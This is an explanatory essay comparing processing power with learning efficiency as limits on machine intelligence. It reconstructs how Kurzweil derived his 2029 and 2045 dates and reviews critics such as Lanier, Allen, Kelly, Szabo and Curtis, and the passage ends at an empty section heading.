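# Processing power or learning efficiency: which limits machine intelligence, and what that means for Kurzweil's timelines

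## What is the difference between processing power and learning efficiency?

Processing power is the amount of arithmetic a computer can do. Learning efficiency is the amount of competence a learner, human or machine, gains from a given amount of experience. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil relied mostly on projections of how much processing power money would buy when he predicted human-level artificial intelligence (AI) for 2029 and the "Singularity", a period of extremely rapid change driven by machine intelligence, for 2045. His critics reply that machine intelligence is limited by the ability to learn well from little experience, which faster chips do not necessarily provide.

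The disagreement is older than today's AI systems. In *Effortless Technique*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a researcher at AGI '06, a 2006 meeting on artificial general intelligence, who proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its processing cycles per second, bits of memory and sensory bandwidth (the rate at which it takes in data from the world). Yudkowsky replied by citing the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who thought programmers should count lines of code as spent rather than produced. Yudkowsky said that an agent that needs more memory, processing power and bandwidth for the same task is surely the less intelligent one.

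A much later comment under the same post argues that he missed the point. The commenter thinks the researcher anticipated the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI systems become more capable mainly by growing larger and training on more data with more computation. On that reading, capacity produces ability, and the words "to accomplish the same task" changed the subject from ability to efficiency. History gives the commenter some support. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* retells the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that methods that scale with computation beat methods built on human expertise. In chess, for example, brute-force search on special hardware overtook programs full of chess knowledge. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a 2024 interview, likewise attributed AI progress to computation, data and trial and error.

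The two claims are compatible. Yudkowsky asked how many resources a given task takes, while the researcher, on a charitable reading, asked what more resources would add to a given design. A chess program that searches a hundred times more positions than before plays better, but it is still inefficient compared with a grandmaster who considers very few. A forecaster needs both comparisons, because predicting ability from growth in capacity requires knowing how well the design turns capacity into ability.

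### How a neural network learns

Engineers measure processing power, or compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. For training an AI system, the total matters more than the speed, since a slower machine can run for longer. Learning efficiency has no single unit. Its most common form is sample efficiency. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes this as how much data a learner needs in a domain before it can work there fluently and competently.

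A neural network is in effect a very long formula full of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers, which store what the network learns. Patel estimates that the largest current language models have roughly five trillion parameters. These models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage and then receives the actual one. An algorithm then slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Processing each token takes arithmetic, and a bigger network needs more of it per token, so data and compute have tended to rise together, which is one reason people confuse them.

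Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights toward whatever scored well. With one common method, according to Patel, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem. It must start with some chance of success or there is nothing to reinforce, so AI companies first pay human experts to write out solutions. A commenter on the forum post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* writes that people learn largely from their own actions and can look for the information they lack. Pretraining mostly presents the model with material from elsewhere.

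A trained model can also learn a task from examples in the text it is reading, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model given five sentences in an invented language, with translations, may be able to translate a sixth. The examples affect its output only while they stay in that text. Continual learning, by contrast, is lasting improvement from experience after a model has gone into use.

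### Three costs of learning

Someone who calls a machine an inefficient learner may mean that it needs a lot of data to train, a lot of experience to master a new task once trained, or a lot of computation per unit of learning.

The amount of data used in training can differ greatly from the amount of experience needed to learn a new task. Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but brings some 16 years of physical intuition to the first lesson. Pretraining corresponds very loosely to those 16 years, and a handful of examples in a prompt corresponds to the lessons. Which amount matters depends on the question. A firm that wants to know how soon a model could take on an unfamiliar job is concerned with the experience needed for that job. The amount of pretraining data matters more to a laboratory checking whether enough text exists to train its next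 model.

How much experience a model needs for a new task also depends on whether it learns in context or through changes to its weights. It may catch a simple pattern from a few examples in context, but according to Patel, building a professional skill into the weights takes at least hundreds of human experts writing sample solutions and grading rules. Quoting only one of these cases can make the same model look like a fast or slow learner.

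The amount of computation can also vary independently of the amount of data. Going over the same ten examples a thousand times takes a thousand times as much arithmetic as going over them once, but no new data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents a test built from unfamiliar games, lists data, time, compute and risk as separate resources. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a physical measure that divides the useful structure a system gains by the work it dissipates while learning.

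### A learner with unlimited computation

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal learner, now called Solomonoff induction, that needs very little data but an infinite amount of computation.

Data alone never settle a prediction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. Most people would still say 0, because "leave the number alone" is a simple rule. A learner with no preference among rules could see the results for every number except 0 and still have no basis for predicting the result for 0. Such a preference is called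 an inductive bias, and a good one lets a learner predict well from three examples, or even one.

Solomonoff's bias favours rules that a short computer program can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) sets out the standard version. The learner starts with every computable explanation and gives each one a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Each extra bit halves the weight. As observations come in, explanations that predict badly lose weight, and the learner's forecast is the weighted average of all the explanations' predictions.

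A short derivation shows why this learner needs so little data. Suppose a predictor that gave probability p to what actually happened loses log₂(1/p) bits, so that a coin-flip guess costs one bit and a confident correct prediction almost nothing. The ideal learner gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability of x under explanation i and wᵢ is that explanation's weight. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ w ν(x) for the true explanation. Taking logarithms, the learner loses at most log₂(1/w) = K bits more than a predictor that knew the truth from the start. If the true rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the excess is at most 1,000 bits in total, even if the sequence never ends. Solomonoff himself proved a similar limit on squared error, as Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, recounts.

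No machine, however fast, can carry out the method exactly. The learner has to consider every candidate program, including about 10^301 that are 1,000 bits long and all the longer ones. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general procedure can identify which. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence of 0s and 1s that the predictor will never learn, by writing down at each step a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less.

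Computable approximations therefore have significantly lower data efficiency than the ideal, as Legg (2006) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* Ebtekar and colleagues describe a trade-off between time and sample efficiency. They also suggest that Plato, given unlimited computing power to search for good ways of predicting, might have found the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a neural network to approximate Solomonoff induction in context, using the output of random programs instead of real data.

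Sterkenburg doubts that the theory makes a good ideal for machine learning. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so two versions of the method can assign very different probabilities to the same data. Ebtekar and colleagues answer by giving the learner access to all the languages and background information already available to its builders. This dispute is about what engineers should take from the ideal, and it doesn't affect the distinction between data and computation. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no small program can create information from nothing. A learner with unlimited computation could therefore extract every pattern from its evidence, but it would still have to be given a stranger's telephone number.

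### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, made efficiency the definition of intelligence. Chollet, an AI researcher, defined it as the rate at which a learner turns experience and priors (what it knows at the start) into new skills, at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. In schematic form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

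and the score is a weighted average over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution must go beyond what the training and the learner's starting knowledge provide. Experience counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner. If a quick learner absorbs in ten steps what takes a slow one a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the first and all hundred for the second.

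Chollet divides by priors and experience because developers can otherwise raise a system's skill with unlimited training data or hand-written knowledge. Such a system can score highly at a task its makers knew about in advance and be unable to do the next one. He also insists that a fair comparison hold both learners to the same level of skill, which is close to Yudkowsky's "same task" condition. Processing power does not appear in the formula, though he lists computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that could be added. By his definition, a faster chip makes a learner more intelligent only if the learner uses the extra arithmetic to get more out of the same experience.

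Chollet offered this definition as a useful one, not the only valid one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tying general intelligence to one class of abstract puzzle, as his ARC tests do, may measure skill at those puzzles instead. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* treats learning efficiency as a flow and deployed intelligence as a stock, so a finished model has zero learning efficiency while its weights are fixed, but can still be intelligent. This distinction seems better suited to discussing forecasts. An employer who wants routine accounts done is buying deployed intelligence and may not care how much data went into it, but learning efficiency matters once the work changes.

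### Two learners

A made-up example shows when processing power decides the outcome and when learning efficiency does. Two learners run on identical machines and must reach the same standard at the same task. The fast one spends a thousandth of a second on each example and needs a million examples. The frugal one spends 100 seconds on each and needs only a hundred. Neither gains anything from seeing an example twice.

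If a learner needs N examples, spends c seconds computing on each, and receives r new examples per second, learning takes roughly N × c seconds (the computing time) or N ÷ r seconds (the time the examples take to arrive), whichever is larger.

| Supply of examples | Fast, wasteful learner | Slow, frugal learner |
|---|---|---|
| Millions already on disk | 17 minutes | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Millions on disk, chips ten times faster | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
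| One new example a minute | 23 months | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| One a minute, chips ten times faster | 23 months | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Only 10,000 examples exist | never | 2 hours 47 minutes |

When data is plentiful, the wasteful learner is ten times faster and uses a tenth of the computation. When examples arrive once a minute, it is much slower than the other learner, and better chips don't help. On the original chips, the two are equally fast when 100 new examples arrive per second.

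More processing power can make up for inefficient learning on some tasks but not others. Patel argues that AI companies can afford ludicrously inefficient training for common office work because they spread its cost over billions of sessions. He also describes reinforcement learning as a way to generate data by using computation. That works where a computer can check the answers, such as by running tests on code. It doesn't work for finding out which patients are alive five years after a new operation, because the hospital has to wait five years for the data.

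## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045, and where does learning enter his argument?

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil calculated his two dates differently. For 2029, he estimated when an affordable computer would match the brain's processing power, then allowed roughly another decade for the software. He based 2045 on hardware alone, projecting that the computers bought worldwide that year would have a billion times the processing power of all human brains combined.

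*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity as vaguer than the older one, the arrival of machine superintelligence. Kurzweil defines it as a period of rapid change, which has no clear starting date, so he had to choose a threshold, and he chose one measured in computation.

### How much computing a brain does

Kurzweil measures computing power in calculations per second (cps), a unit loosely comparable to FLOP/s. His best-known estimate for the brain comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who started from the retina. Part of the retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, making about ten million detections per second. Moravec, who had spent decades programming robots to see, estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions to do one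 detection equally well, or a billion instructions per second for all of them. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retinal neurons that do this work, so Moravec multiplied by 75,000 and got roughly 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Kurzweil adds two estimates of the same kind. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts calculated that a computer needs 10^11 cps to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is again about 10^14 cps. A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum, a region that coordinates movement, using 10^8 cps. Scaling that up to 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 cps. Kurzweil then used 10^16 to be safe. He estimates that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10^19 cps, but he thinks this is necessary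 only for copying a particular person's mind.

All three estimates measure the computation needed to run an ability that already works. Moravec's hundred instructions cover running a finished edge detector, but not the process that produced it.

Kurzweil is not worried about errors in these numbers, because exponential growth would make up for them. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, he writes, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A millionfold error would delay it by about fifteen years, and a billionfold error by about twenty-one.

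### From the price of computing to 2045

Kurzweil explains the price trend by what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of information technology helps engineers design the next, so computing gets exponentially cheaper. He treats Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as one stretch of a trend that goes back to electromechanical calculators. He also thinks the doubling has sped up. In *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), an article for Scientific American, he wrote that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time of writing.

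In 2005 a personal computer could do a little over 10^9 calculations per second. On Kurzweil's chart, personal computers reach 10^16, the equivalent of one human brain, by 2025. He brought the date for a $1,000 machine with that capacity forward to about 2020, arguing that special-purpose chips do repetitive work far more cheaply and that most of the computing power on the internet sits idle.

Kurzweil multiplied 10^16 calculations per second (cps) per person by ten billion people to get 10^26 cps for humanity. He assumed that annual spending on computing would rise from $100 billion in 2005 to $1 trillion by 2030, and he used the same $1 trillion figure for the 2040s.

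| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10^17 cps | 10^26 cps |
| World spending on computing in a year | $10^12 | $10^12 |
| New capacity in a year | 10^26 cps | 10^35 cps |
| All human brains | 10^26 cps | 10^26 cps |
| New capacity compared with all brains | equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil expects the computing capacity produced each year to match that of the whole human race by the early 2030s. He does not place the Singularity there, because that much computation "does not yet correspond to a profound expansion of our intelligence". He expects such an expansion by the mid-2040s, so he settled on 2045.

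The factor of a billion follows largely from the choice of dollar amounts, since a trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000. The ratio reaches a billion in whatever year $1,000 buys the equivalent of all human brains combined. Kurzweil gives different dates for that year: the mid-2040s in the calculation above, "by 2050" elsewhere in the same chapter, and 2055, plus or minus a year or two, in the Scientific American article. By his own rule, the last date would move the Singularity from 2045 to about 2055.

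The final stretch of the curve is also very steep. To get from 10^17 cps per $1,000 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s, computing power per dollar has to double about every five months. Kurzweil also mentions a higher starting figure of 10^20, which includes special chips and borrowed idle computer time. From that figure, doubling every eight months would be enough.

### Software by copying the brain

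Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence and the software "even more critical". Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, described his method as a crude comparison of neurons with transistors. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil called this description an oversimplification. He wrote that the figure of 10^16 covers only the hardware and that he had analysed the software separately.

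Kurzweil's plan was to copy the software from the brain. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail, work out what each of several hundred regions does, and write programs that do the same. They would not need to imitate every neuron, because a whole region often behaves more simply than its parts. Watts had already written a program based on the brain's auditory pathways that could locate and identify sounds in real time, and Kurzweil treated it as evidence that the approach works.

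He then applied the same exponential reasoning to brain scanning and modeling. He wrote that the resolution of scanning tools was doubling each year, that databases of scans and brain models were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. He predicted that in the 2020s, billions of microscopic robots would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its activity. By 2029, he expected a simulation of human intelligence to pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The small size of the human genome gave him further confidence, since it limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be.

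Kurzweil first gave the 2029 date in a 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, before he made this version of the argument. In the 1980s he had offered a range from 2020 to 2050. Journalists often reduce the argument to a hardware threshold. Darren Orf (2026), in a Popular Mechanics article that the Croatian newspaper Glas Slavonije reprinted, writes that Kurzweil tied human-level AI to machines capable of a trillion operations per second. That figure is a ten-thousandth of the brain estimate in the 2005 book, and Orf's account leaves out the software. In a 2005 review of the book, which he republished as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin mentions progress in software but calls Moore's law the key to the argument.

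### Where hardware stands in for intelligence

Kurzweil's argument for 2045 rests almost entirely on hardware, but it is unfair to say the same of his argument for 2029. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the argument line by line in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, and none of the steps leading to 2045 involves software.

AI Impacts also finds several gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares the computers built in one year with all the brains alive at the time, although this makes little difference if computers last only a few years. He points out that machines are more accurate than people and can always run at full capacity, but this doesn't show that they are better overall. AI Impacts sees no reason why the great disruption should wait for a factor of a billion, though it allows that the number might be an upper bound. Its most important objection is that Kurzweil argues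 software will develop fast without comparing its pace with that of hardware or measuring it in years.

That charge is too strong if taken literally, because Kurzweil does give a number of years. He expects the hardware for a brain by about 2020 and says the software will take "about a decade longer". But he doesn't derive the decade from anything. He calculates the hardware date from a growth rate and a target of 10^16 cps. For software, he gives growth rates for the sharpness of brain scans and the size of databases, and he has a target for the scans, which must show individual connections between neurons. He has no comparable way to measure how well researchers understand what they see, or how much they still need to understand. AI Impacts similarly says that settling the matter would take better measures of progress in neuroscience.

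The 2045 calculation doesn't even include the unexplained decade. If researchers needed until 2060 to work out the brain's methods, every number in the table would stay the same, and the calculation would still give 2045.

Kurzweil assumes that the software problem will be solved by 2029, and from then on he uses processing power as his measure of intelligence. This conflation is narrower than the claim that speed is intelligence, which he never makes. It leads him to describe 10^35 cps of new computers as "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today".

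This step has a reasonable defence. Once someone has a program with human abilities, extra hardware will run more copies of it, or faster ones, and both increase the total amount of thinking. But the 2045 date can then be no more reliable than the 2029 one. The defence also assumes that a mind that runs a thousand times faster learns a thousand times faster.

### What Kurzweil says about learning

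Kurzweil writes about learning fairly often, and usually treats it as something the right kind of software will handle. In the Scientific American article, he describes self-organising methods, including neural networks, that gradually pick up patterns much as people do. He had built such systems himself. In the 2005 book, he recalls that staff at one of his companies spent years teaching a computer to recognise continuous speech, using thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its mistakes. Those figures indicate how much experience the machine needed, but he uses the example to argue that any other computer could then download the result in seconds.

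His estimate of human memory has a similar gap. He puts an expert's knowledge of a field at about 100,000 "chunks", such as the board positions a chess master recognises. He guesses that a person's total knowledge is a hundred times larger and allows a million bits per chunk, which gives 10^13 bits. He then calculates that $1,000 would buy that much memory around 2018. He doesn't estimate how much reading, practice and correction it takes to fill that memory.

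Kurzweil comes closest to treating processing speed as learning speed in *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge from a few years before the book. He says a human-level machine will need an education but could get through 20 years' worth in a few weeks or even a few days. That is several hundred to a few thousand times faster than a person, and it is possible only if every part of the education speeds up with the machine. Reading probably would, but a machine studying medicine would still have to wait to see whether a patient recovers.

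A commenter on the LessWrong review raised Amdahl's law and asked how far computing power can substitute for other things. Under this engineering rule, speeding up part of a job can't bring the total time below what the rest of the job takes. If a tenth of a 20-year education is spent waiting for the world to respond, faster chips can't bring the total below two years.

Kurzweil's 2005 plan implicitly answered the question of learning efficiency. A faithful copy of the brain's methods would learn from as little experience as a person does, because it would learn in the same way. It would also need no more computation than a brain. Twenty years of learning at 10^16 cps would take about 6 × 10^24 calculations in total. Kurzweil therefore needed no separate estimate of sample efficiency, as long as the software really copied the brain's methods.

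If the software comes from somewhere else, Kurzweil gives no estimate, and his rule about errors only partly makes up for this. On his figures, a method that needs a thousand times more computation than the brain would cause a delay of about eight years, but he doesn't say how much delay to expect from a method that needs a thousand times more experience.

### The 2024 book

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates but expected the software to come from neural networks that learn from examples instead of from brain scanning. He recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt had invented the Perceptron, an early single-layer network that could recognise printed letters but did worse when their size or font changed. He told Kurzweil that more layers would solve the problem. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than was practical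 then, and Kurzweil writes that hardware finally "unlocked their latent potential" in the mid-2010s.

Kurzweil says one advantage of neural networks is that they let people solve problems "without understanding them". In 2005, his plan depended on understanding the brain. He still compares deep networks with the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, but the networks' designers did not copy their training methods from a scanned brain. This newer approach does not guarantee that the networks will learn from as little experience as a person does.

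He acknowledges that training usually takes "a very substantial amount" of data, but doesn't say how much. He also treats examples as something that cheaper hardware supplies, writing that by the 2010s it was "cheap enough to marshal sufficient computational power and training examples". That is true of examples someone has already recorded, such as photographs and web pages, but the price of chips has much less effect on the supply of examples that nobody has collected. He also notes that a network can exceed 90 percent accuracy when only 60 percent of its training labels are correct, because the errors cancel out in a large enough dataset. This tolerance for wrong labels depends on having a great many examples.

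The threshold for 2045 also changed. The 2024 book predicts that by then people will have connected their brains to computers and expanded their minds "many millions-fold". The 2005 calculation implied a billionfold expansion for each person if shared equally. The requirement fell by a factor of perhaps several hundred, but the year stayed the same. Kurzweil says that events are on schedule, and he reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling roughly every sixteen months. He also takes encouragement from other forecasters. The consensus forecast on the prediction website Metaculus had ranged between the 2040s and the 2050s, but it had moved to 2029 by May 2022 and later fell as low as 2026.

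He has not changed the dates since. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (ma.hu).

### The bet on 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and Kurzweil's case at the time relied on reverse-engineering the brain. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) described the standard as communicating by text at least as competently as a person.

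Their version of the test is demanding. Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, three judges interview one computer and three people. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, a total of 24 hours. Kurzweil expected a long period of doubtful claims before a machine really passed, and in 2014 he rejected one such claim about the chatbot Eugene Goostman.

The two-hour interviews can test some kinds of learning, because a judge has time to teach the candidate an unfamiliar game and see how quickly it learns. But they don't measure how much experience the computer had beforehand. A computer that needed thousands of lifetimes of reading to hold a normal conversation could still win Kurzweil his bet.

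## What did critics in the 2000s say was missing?

Most of Kurzweil's early critics accepted that computers would keep getting cheaper but doubted that intelligent software would follow. Some blamed the way people write programs, and others blamed the slow progress of neuroscience. A third group, the only one to address learning efficiency, thought that a machine would lack the experiments or data it needed to learn from.

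### Lanier on software

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, argued in *One Half a Manifesto*, published on Edge in September 2000, that software does not improve along with hardware. He accepted Moore's law, and guessed that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years. But he also described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up the new machines' extra capacity.

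Lanier's example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search them. Around 1990 the job took an hour. On the much faster laptop he owned in 2000, it ran overnight. This is partly because many procedures take far more than twice as long when the problem doubles in size. A program that compares every file with every other file does four times the work for twice the files, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 32 times as many files in the same time. The capacity of hard disks had also grown faster than the speed of the connections to them. Lanier also blamed old code and what he called brittleness, the tendency of a program to fail completely when one part is slightly wrong.

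He didn't expect software to escape these problems by evolving on its own. More than a decade of research on evolving programs had produced some impressive isolated results, he wrote, but nothing that made software in general better. In every example he knew of, things that could change quickly could change only a little. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

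Kurzweil replied in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that complex software already landed aircraft and monitored hospital patients with very few failures, and that programs felt slow mainly because users kept asking for more features. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, compared with about one year for computing power per dollar. He wrote that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier.

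At those rates, programmers become about 18 times more productive in 25 years, while a dollar buys about 33 million times as much computing. Kurzweil had a good case that software was improving, but his own estimate supported Lanier's claim that it lagged far behind hardware.

Lanier's complaint is about software in general. An indexing program doesn't learn, and old code causes as much trouble in a payroll system as in an AI. Kurzweil's best answer was that his own field, pattern recognition, used self-organising methods such as neural networks, so a system could become more complex without programmers writing more brittle rules. These methods need less hand-written code, but they need training data instead.

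Kurzweil once came close to measuring that need. He wrote that speech recognition software in 1985 cost $5,000, had a 1,000-word vocabulary and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 package had a 100,000-word vocabulary and needed five minutes. Training time fell 36-fold, but that counts only the customer's time, not earlier training such as the thousands of hours of recordings at Kurzweil's own company.

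### Allen and Greaves on the brain

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that the Singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their case. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and the software would have to come from understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these would succeed in time.

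They called their main reason the "complexity brake". In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reproduces, they write that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as researchers learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. Kurzweil had assumed that working models would soon follow better scans. If the brake is real, each doubling in scan resolution adds less understanding than the last, and theory could advance slowly even while data grows exponentially.

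Kurzweil answered about a week later, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He wrote that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. Critics of his previous book had objected that software was "stuck in the mud" and that the brain was too complicated, and he had written the 2005 book specifically to address those objections.

Kurzweil had already made his argument about complexity in his reply to Lanier. He estimated that the human genome, with the repetitions removed, holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. A description of the brain's wiring would take about a million times as much. The genome is too small to list every connection, so it must specify processes that produce them.

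This is a good argument that the brain's initial design is simpler than the finished brain, but it doesn't explain where the rest of the information comes from. Kurzweil attributed it to chance and to the connections gradually adapting to the person's environment. Chance can't supply knowledge of the world, so most of what an adult knows must come from experience. An engineer who reproduced those 23 million bytes perfectly would have something like a newborn baby and would still have to educate it.

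The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves, in an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* picks up, said that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Whether Cannon is right depends on what the scan records. A map showing only which neurons connect leaves out how those connections change with experience, and a simulation without such changes could not learn.

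The complexity brake is a strong objection to Kurzweil's 2005 plan but a much weaker one to the neural networks in his 2024 book, because it concerns the difficulty of understanding the brain.

Even where the objection applies, it does not establish when human-level AI will arrive. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson guessed that it would take many more centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's law is useless for predicting when a research breakthrough will happen, but that not knowing how to build AI is no evidence that it is far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off.

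### Kelly on experiments

Kevin Kelly's objection applies even if someone has already written the software. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium, he imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argued that no one, however clever, can work out how cells age just by reading the literature. That takes experiments, and the metabolism of living cells limits how fast those experiments can go. Computer simulations can run quickly, but researchers have to check them against real cells, so the same limit applies. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would likewise learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

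This objection concerns learning from data that nobody has collected yet. Kelly did not dispute that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps significantly, but he argued that the results would not be instant.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that a more intelligent agent needs less information to reach a given conclusion. Ancient civilisations, for example, had everything needed to make hot-air balloons but apparently never did. People also had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope good enough to discover cells. The author suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand.

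That is a claim about learning efficiency, and it comes from the optimistic side. The examples of balloons and lenses suggest that people overlook things their evidence would support. But the ratio of ten to a thousand is only a guess, and the argument assumes that the machine will learn better than a person. A machine that needed more data than people do would make Kelly's problem worse.

The reply's most striking evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a study of recognition, which draws on earlier learning. Half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. They already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one person out of 10,000 famous people takes only about 13 bits. Anyone who had never seen a portrait of Napoleon would have failed even with a sharp photograph of one.

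The author also argues that researchers can speed up experiments by making them smaller, choosing them better and running many at once. One laboratory machine tests 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. This is a good answer for chemistry, where each test is quick and the difficulty is the number of tests, but a poor one for ageing, Kelly's main example. A laboratory can give a thousand drugs to a thousand groups of mice on the same day, but it will still take two or three years to find out whether any of them makes mice live longer.

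### Szabo on simulation

*Think Twice* also expressed hope that fast simulations would eventually replace many slow experiments. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who had worked extensively with machine learning, was much less hopeful. His main example was the evolutionary algorithm, a program that generates many candidate designs, scores them, and makes variations on the best ones. To score a design for an electric circuit, the program has to simulate the circuit. If the simulation leaves out something important, such as heat, the program can settle on a circuit that burns out when someone builds it.

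Szabo noted that John Koza, a pioneer of this method, had discovered about 20 useful inventions in about 20 years, largely in electronics, where simulation is easy. He also doubted that the method could speed itself up, because a program that evolves better evolutionary programs can score each candidate only by running it. He therefore expected fast progress in areas that computers can simulate well and slow progress elsewhere, with no runaway growth.

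Szabo's objection about learning from data is more precise than Kelly's because it identifies where the data comes from. But it applies only to learners that practise in a simulation. Szabo himself mentioned an exception, that a computer can rediscover Kepler's laws of planetary motion within seconds from records of the planets' orbits. Learners of that kind need enough accurate records instead of a simulation.

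According to a comment below his post, learning curves are typically logarithmic, so machine learning does not double in ability when hardware does. On a logarithmic curve, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of skill. If resources double every two years, this exponential growth produces only steady improvement. The comment includes no measurements, so the amount added each time could be large or small.

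### Curtis on continuous learning

Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, criticised Kurzweil's date in *Software and the Singularity* (2010), a post for the Lifeboat Foundation, an organisation concerned with technological risks. He did so partly because the software of the day had no continuous learning built in. He thought computers were already fast enough, so the benefits of the Singularity could arrive as soon as people wrote smarter software, possibly before Kurzweil's date.

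He argued that extra processing power makes a program finish sooner without changing its answer. A computer a thousand times too slow to recognise a house in real time should still recognise it, but take a thousand times as long. Yet nobody had demonstrated vision software that worked reliably at any speed, which suggested to him that the software was missing.

This reasoning works for a finished program but not for one that has to learn, because slow hardware can prevent anyone from finishing it. A training run that takes a month on a suitable computer would take 83 years on one a thousand times slower. The lack of good vision software in 2010 therefore didn't rule out a shortage of processing power, contrary to what Curtis thought.

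In the comments he explained that by continuous learning he meant software that constantly adapts to its user. His objection was about whether programs keep learning from data. He didn't ask how much experience they would need, though one commenter touched on this. The commenter wrote that one could either spend thirty years programming intelligence or spend fifteen minutes setting up a statistical learner and then thirty years teaching it.

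### Why a late arrival could be more sudden

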